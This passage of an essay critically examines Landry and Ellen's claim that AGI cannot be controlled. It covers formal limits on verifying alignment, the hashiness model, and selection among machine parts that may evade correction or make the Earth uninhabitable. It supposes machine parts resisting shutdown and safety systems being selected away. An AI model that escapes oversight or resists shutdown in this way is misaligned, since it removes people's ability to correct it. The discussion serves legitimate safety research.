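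Melo and colleagues prove that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AIs, but they also argue that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned ones by combining components and operations already proved safe. They also describe a simple filter for an AI that always halts, in which a judging program inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe one. They acknowledge that somebody has to write the judging program. For an AGI that runs mines and power stations, that program would have to identify which physical actions eventually harm people, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether it could.

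Landry also told Rutt that the impossibility is "over-determined", because safety requires five things: knowing an AI's inputs, modelling it, predicting its outputs, comparing them with a standard and constraining its behaviour. He said that none of these is "always" possible, then described all five as missing. But a doctor who cannot always diagnose an illness can still diagnose many. Landry needs to show that the five fail for every possible AGI, or at least in the cases that matter for safety.

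He could answer that an AGI rewrites itself, so even a verified design soon becomes an arbitrary program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a theorem about rules for modifying programs. If a rule destroys a desired property in at least one case, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether the rule leaves the property's presence or absence unchanged. The same escape remains open, at least in principle, because an AGI could adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety. That might make it slow to learn, and nobody knows how to write such proofs for large neural networks, which resemble Landry's alien message because their developers train them instead of designing them line by line.

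### The hashiness model

One commenter asked Ellen for a succinct but fully specified argument that AGI is uncontrollable, ideally a formal one based on a simple setup. Ellen replied that a simple argument would not be fully specified, a fully specified one would overwhelm readers, and a formal one would require them to learn its language. The commenter later withdrew the request, saying it was not very sensible, but still thought a toy model would be a big step forward.

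The commenter gave up too easily, because mathematicians often make a model both simple and fully specified by describing a very small world. Landry and Sandberg tried something like this with the hashiness model, which they reached in the fifth of a series of conversations. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) invited mathematicians to help turn the model into a proof.

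The model represents the AGI and its alignment system as binary functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. Sandberg proposes varying the functions' circuit complexity, roughly the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute them, and their "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. The name comes from cryptographic hash functions, in which changing one input bit typically flips about half of the output bits. The question is whether the alignment system can find predicates (yes-or-no tests) that keep the AGI's outputs acceptable.

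Suppose an output is acceptable only if it begins with 0. If the function copies its input, the controller can block every input that begins with 1. But there is no known shortcut for predicting how the output of a good cryptographic hash will begin, so the controller would have to run the whole function to find out. Sandberg argues that as the desired behaviour becomes more complex and abstract, the resources needed to guarantee it become unattainable.

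A controller that can run the function can still inspect the result and block it, as the filter of Melo and colleagues does. The model therefore has to either make the controller too weak to do this or place the harm later, in what an output causes in the world. Ellen does both. He describes the control system as necessarily less complex than the machinery, and asks how finely the lethal and harmless sequences of outputs are mixed.

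An AGI may well not be very hashy. Cryptographers work hard to make functions hashy, so that a small change in the input changes the output unpredictably. Most engineers want a small change to have a small effect, as when a small turn of a steering wheel slightly changes a car's direction. A neural network also has to treat similar inputs similarly to learn anything useful. Ellen says the model is meant to work under conservative assumptions about how far an AGI is from a cryptographic hash, but the proof would have to show that every self-sufficient AGI is hashy enough. If the theorem covered only hashy functions, designers could still choose less hashy ones.

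No such proof existed when the project began. Ellen wrote that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability" from empirically sound premises. Landry's formalisation relied partly on computer programs, and other researchers could not readily check it. Conveying the model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation. Ellen asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model. He admitted that he could offer no good evidence in advance that the effort would be worthwhile.

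The team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025, and a mathematician from outside AI safety was due to start separate work in December 2024. No paper from the collaboration appears to have come out by December 2026. The delay doesn't show that the idea is wrong, since difficult proofs often take longer than planned, but there is still no published theorem that supports uncontainability.

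### Formal limits that others have proved

Other researchers have published results with explicit definitions and proofs. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a test of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it never passes a misaligned system, it never rejects an aligned one, and it runs in a reasonable time.

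Agarwal's example is a system that answers 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who never tries an input in that gap cannot tell them apart. A careful tester has to reject both, including the aligned one. (A tester who could read the threshold in the code would have no such trouble, so the example shows a limit on testing from outside more than on verification in general.)

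Any two of the three are achievable, and this is the part that matters for Landry's argument. A society worried about extinction could use a quick test that never passes a dangerous system and accept that it will reject many safe ones. It would need at least one useful AGI to pass, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise notes that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

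Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe AI agents as language models coupled to a general computer. Their central example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then requires predicting whether the first program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. A designer can avoid this particular problem by not building an agent that runs a dangerous program when another program finishes.

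Franco and Gershenson also show that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. This result is the closest to Landry's picture of AGI as a changing population of connected parts. It counts against any plan that certifies each part separately and assumes the whole will be safe. But it shows only that safe parts can combine unsafely, while Landry's conclusion requires that they inevitably do. He relies on selection among the effects that escape control to argue for that stronger claim.

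## Why would self-sufficient machines make the Earth uninhabitable?

Landry expects the errors of a system that nobody fully controls to build up in one lethal direction, rather than scatter and partly cancel out, which could leave the system harmless. His reason is substrate-needs convergence (SNC). The "substrate" is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or carbon compounds for living bodies. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry called AGI "the final ecological hazard", meaning that it would permanently end every ecosystem.

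### Selection without a goal

A self-sufficient machine economy is a population of parts that wear out, such as chips, motors and pipes. To replace them, it has to run mines, chemical plants and factories. The replacements vary, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists several causes: cosmic rays flip bits, programs learn new code, assembly changes slightly, and old parts get connected in new ways.

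Some of these differences affect how long a part lasts or how many copies the factories make. Suppose one warehouse's software happens to learn to flood the building with nitrogen. Metal corrodes more slowly without oxygen, so the spare parts last longer, the factories they supply do better, and more new warehouses receive a copy of that software. After enough rounds of copying, most warehouses hold nitrogen, although no program had the goal of removing oxygen and perhaps none recorded that it was happening.

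Ellen expects the same process to act on countless side effects at once. Parts that help create the conditions for making more of them become more common, whatever their designers intended. Since those conditions differ from what human bodies need, the environment drifts until people can't live in it.

SNC differs from instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate aims. An AI told to cure cancer might acquire more computers because they would help, and that danger comes from its planning. The danger in SNC comes from selection among the AI's parts, which requires no plan. Ellen objects when critics speak of machines having an "incentive" to ruin the Earth, and points out that small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn hair-like growths into feathers. Giving an AI a goal that includes human welfare might therefore stop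 it from planning against people but would not, according to SNC, stop the selection.

Petillo connects the two ideas in *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up to his nine-step summary. He describes SNC as instrumental convergence plus the claim that the implicit value of growth eventually overrides the goals an AI began with. He illustrates the drift with the plough, which people adopted to grow more food. The surpluses supported dense populations, powerful elites and large wars, and these created demand for further technology. This is a good example of drift that no inventor of the plough planned, although it did not wipe out the people who used ploughs.

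Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen argues that machine evolution would be faster than biological evolution because it would start from working code instead of from scratch, code copies almost instantly, and factories can turn out hardware in days or months. These are good reasons, but deriving the 500-year figure would also require estimates of how quickly harmful variants arise and spread.

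### Do machines need a planet that kills people?

Petillo considers the conflict between machine and human needs uncontroversial, since factories make silicon wafers using deadly temperatures and chemicals. Landry's side adds that most reactions of carbon compounds happen between −100 and 500 °C, while most reactions of silica happen between 500 and 3,000 °C.

This shows only that machines need deadly conditions in some places. A chip factory's furnaces can reach 1,000 °C inside a building where people work at room temperature. Ellen also says that hardware, being chemically inert, tolerates a wider range of conditions than bodies do. That weakens the case, because a machine that works well in the present climate gains less from changing it.

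Waste heat makes a better argument because it depends only on growth. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If a machine economy on Earth increased that tenfold every century, or about 2.3 per cent a year, it would use 20,000 terawatts after 300 years, about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the energy came from nuclear fusion or fission, the heat alone would warm the surface by roughly 10 °C. So machines could make the Earth unlivable even if they didn't need heat. But this harm would be easy to detect, and a control system would have centuries of warning.

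Ellen anticipates this reply and says that temperature and pressure are misleading examples because engineers can measure them, whereas machines would need innumerable other conditions that no control system tracks. He may be right, but he doesn't identify a condition that machines would change worldwide, that would kill people, and that nobody could detect in time.

Landry's side also argues that machines would be dangerous even if their chips were carbon-based, since humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources despite having very similar bodies. This argument is easier to believe because it relies on competition for land, energy and materials rather than on poisoning. The outcome then depends less on chemistry and more on whether anything stops the machines from expanding.

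### What would hold the machines back?

Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* supplies the economic half of the argument. If machines and organic life need different surroundings, something must keep them apart. Humans could not maintain such a barrier against stronger machinery, so the machines would have to maintain it. Landry thinks they would do so only in return for something, and he divides everything humans could offer into three kinds of labour:

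- **Physical labour.** Machines already move heavier loads for longer, and in places where people would die.
- **Intellectual labour.** Computers process and share information much faster, and the purpose of AGI is to automate this work.
- **Reproductive labour.** Machines reproduce in factories, so human reproduction contributes nothing to them.

With nothing to trade, humans lose the barrier, and then their habitat.

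Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, since each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But it doesn't guarantee that both sides can earn a living. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry arrived, but for most of that work they were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

A commenter on the lay summary of the dialogue made a stronger objection. She said the argument restated the ordinary alignment problem, in which an AI that nobody has designed to care about people won't care about them. If developers could build an AI that did care, she said, it wouldn't need to be paid. Landry answered that two agents stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism (the way they take in and use energy), and he called this a general theory of alignment. He presents this link as necessary but doesn't derive it. Shared needs probably help people cooperate, but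 people also sometimes protect things that have nothing to do with their own metabolism, such as ancient ruins.

The economic half of the argument is more persuasive as an account of which protections would disappear. A critic of the Stop AI post pointed out that people and automated systems in semiconductor factories notice and correct errors before they build up and kill everyone inside. Ellen replied that these corrections depend partly on pressure from human workers and suppliers, which full automation would remove.

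Ellen is right about the market pressure, but it has never been enough on its own. Leaded petrol harmed the public for decades while refineries had no trouble finding workers. It disappeared because researchers measured the harm and governments banned the fuel. Deliberate control succeeded where market pressure had failed, though the people who wrote the rules had to breathe the same air. Petillo applies this last point to humanity in general. People damage the biosphere, but they have a lasting reason to stop because they depend on it, and self-sufficient machines would have no such reason.

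One reader suggested building monitors that shut an AGI down whenever it harms people, so that its survival would depend on human survival. Another thought that an aligned AGI would shut itself down if it found SNC to be true. Petillo replied that this might work in a laboratory, but that after deployment the parts hardest to switch off would be the ones to survive. This is a good reason to settle whether SNC is true before building anything self-sufficient.

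### A race between growth and correction

Whether such safeguards would last depends on how fast harmful variants spread and how fast correction removes them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of copies of a harmful variant grows by 5 per cent per production cycle, and that correction then removes a fixed share of them.

| Share removed per cycle | Net change per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
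| 0% | +5% | Doubles in about 14 cycles |
| 4% | +0.8% | Doubles in about 87 cycles |
| 4.8% | About 0% | Stays roughly level |
| 6% | −1.3% | Halves in about 53 cycles |

The variant spreads only if correction removes less than about 4.8 per cent of its copies per cycle, because 1.05 × (1 − 0.048) is about 1. So correction can miss most copies in every cycle and the variant will still decline. This conflicts with the claim in *No People as Pets* that the barrier must be perfect forever because one pinhole would let the machines consume everything. A pinhole is fatal only if whatever gets through grows faster than anyone removes it. Rats overran the island of South Georgia after ships brought them there, but conservationists later eradicated them.

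Ellen's best answer is that correction itself selects for variants that escape detection, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose correction removes half of an obvious variant each cycle but only 1 per cent of a well-hidden one. The obvious variant soon vanishes, while the hidden one grows by about 4 per cent per cycle. A high average rate of correction therefore proves little, because the variants that matter are the ones it is least likely to remove.

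Ellen adds that these variants need not be parasites. A parasite weakens its host, so the host evolves defences. A variant that poisoned humans while making factories more productive would help the machinery around it, and a safety system that killed the variant would burden that machinery. He compares the safety system to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove the safety system.

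Petillo compares the problem to cancer, which the immune system usually but not always suppresses, and leaves open whether an AGI would do better or worse than a body. Suppression can keep pace with size. Elephants have many times more cells than humans but seem less likely to die of cancer, and biologists think one reason is that they carry about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. But elephants evolved this protection because cancer kills them, and Ellen argues that poisoning humans would not kill the machines.

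Machines are also easier to control than cells because a factory part can't divide by itself and is copied only when a production system orders a copy. Whoever sets the ordering rules can decide which parts get copied, as farmers choose which seed to plant. Ellen would answer that the production system is also made of changing parts. Even then, selection would have to corrupt the ordering rules before it could spread many other changes, so designers would know where to concentrate their defences.

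Petillo tried to express the race as a formula, y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, positive meaning good. The exponent a describes how fast the power of control grows with capability, and b describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If b is larger than a, y is negative whenever x is above 1. Petillo also assumes that an AI with x below 1 would be too weak to prevent disasters, such as other people building dangerous AIs.

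The formula puts the turning point at 1 only because it leaves out the starting strengths. With a = 1 and b = 2, an AI at x = 10 has a score of −90. But if control starts 1,000 times stronger, the formula becomes 1,000x − x², which stays positive until x reaches 1,000. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Petillo said he was not sure what a proof of his assumptions would involve.

### Toilet training and sacred cows

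The longest exchange about SNC was between Ellen and Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter who accepted that the pressure from machines' physical needs is real. Porter doubted that this pressure must outweigh every opposing one, and he asked what made that logically necessary. He thought Ellen had described a plausible scenario but weakened the case for it by calling it inevitable.

Porter suggested that machines could leave Earth, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of resources. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would have the existing mines and factories and would multiply. *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian* adds that an AGI running many factories at once would not need to choose between Earth and space, and could develop any place worth the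 resources. These replies are convincing, because having room to grow elsewhere doesn't protect the Earth unless something also keeps the machines away from it.

Porter then asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, that a child's mistakes do limited damage, and that a child stops growing. In a large population of machines, she said, a few that disobeyed could be enough to kill everyone. Porter replied that alignment researchers are trying to build into machines what evolution gave children. Ellen agreed that this was their aim, but said the question was whether such constraints could survive once the machinery began to modify itself, which brought the two back to the limits of control.

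Porter's next example was the sacred cow. India's Hindu majority could eat its cattle but has mostly refused to, which suggests that a culture can restrain a more intelligent species for a very long time. Ellen answered that humans and cows need similar environments, that some people in India do slaughter or export cattle, and that machines would need almost perfect restraint. He also said that Hinduism, at only about 4,000 years old, is young on an evolutionary timescale.

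The last point doesn't fit the rest of his case. Ellen says the long term means decades to centuries in practice, and Landry expects extinction within 500 years. By that standard, 4,000 years of restraint would be a great success. Ellen could say that machines evolve faster than people, but they can also copy a rule more accurately than people pass on a religion. His point about imperfect restraint is better, because India's cattle survive some slaughter, while humanity might not survive a few rogue factories.

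Porter also raised the possibility of symbiosis, which evolution has often produced, and of safeguards so redundant that all of them would have to fail at once. Ellen answered that we can learn little from past partnerships between organisms about partnerships with machines, which would have no use for humans. On safeguards, he answered that an AGI would keep changing, as Landry's side also did when discussing aircraft.

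All these replies rely on what Ellen calls a "fundamental inequality", that control reaches only some of a system's effects while selection acts on any effect that helps a part persist. But a wider reach doesn't make selection stronger. Most side effects make no difference to how many copies a part leaves, and chance can outweigh a very small advantage. Ellen reported that one reader of the exchange thought the victory of evolution over control "seems more asserted than proven", and that description is fair.

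### Does "eventually" mean "certainly"?

Petillo's sequence *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents the theory that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. One reader suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising did not assume this.

Infinite time alone would not make extinction certain, because humanity's chance of survival also depends on how the yearly risk changes. The table gives that chance under three invented patterns of risk.

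| Yearly risk | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and halves each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the last row the risks add up to only 2 per cent, however long the machines run. In the middle row the risk keeps falling, but too slowly, so extinction is eventually certain, though still unlikely within a million years. Anyone arguing that safe AGI is impossible therefore has to explain why the risk cannot keep falling fast enough. To support Landry's timescale, they also have to show that the risk stays high. A permanent risk of one in a billion per year would eventually make extinction certain, but by then the ageing Sun would probably have made the Earth uninhabitable.

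Landry's side argues that an AGI keeps creating new ways to fail because it keeps learning and adding parts. But it could also keep improving its defences, or stop growing. The second possibility matters because SNC is about machinery that persists and changes, and designers might limit both.

A commenter debating Landry proposed an aligned AGI that spends 20 years giving humanity protective technology and then destroys itself. Landry answered that some of its parts might resist, that another AGI might not follow the plan, and that asking an AGI to contain its own effects is like asking an exploding nuclear bomb to contain its blast. The first two are real dangers. The bomb analogy is less helpful, since a nuclear reactor also runs on a chain reaction, which its operators control by keeping it slow enough to correct. The commenter also argued that AGI should be judged against how long humanity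 would last without it. By that standard, an imperfect AGI could be worth having if it removed more risk than it added.

### Similar warnings that stop short of impossibility

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AIs will vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AIs. Unlike Landry, he allows for countermeasures, including careful design of AIs' motivations, limits on what they may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

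The critic who raised the factory objection used this to challenge Ellen's figure of more than 99 per cent. If people can make harmless AIs spread faster than harmful ones, selection works in humanity's favour. In the invented example above, the harmful variant would no longer gain 5 per cent per cycle. Ellen replied that Hendrycks considers competing agents, whereas selection also acts on the parts inside them and can turn existing functions to new uses. The countermeasures would therefore have more to cover, but this doesn't show that they must fail.

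*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is closer to the economic half of Landry's case. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any AI seizing power, and people could permanently lose the ability to correct them. The paper treats this as a possible existential catastrophe and proposes ways to reduce the risk, such as measuring how much influence people still have and limiting AI's influence.

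Unlike SNC, this argument doesn't depend on the chemistry of silicon, on selection among machine parts or on a proof that control must fail. It is also easier to check, because researchers can track wages, tax revenues and who makes decisions long before any machine economy is self-sufficient. One commenter on this risk noted that AIs would have no reason of their own to keep the area around their data centres fit for humans. But the commenter expected aligned AIs to remain under the control of some group of people, who would want most of the Earth to stay habitable.
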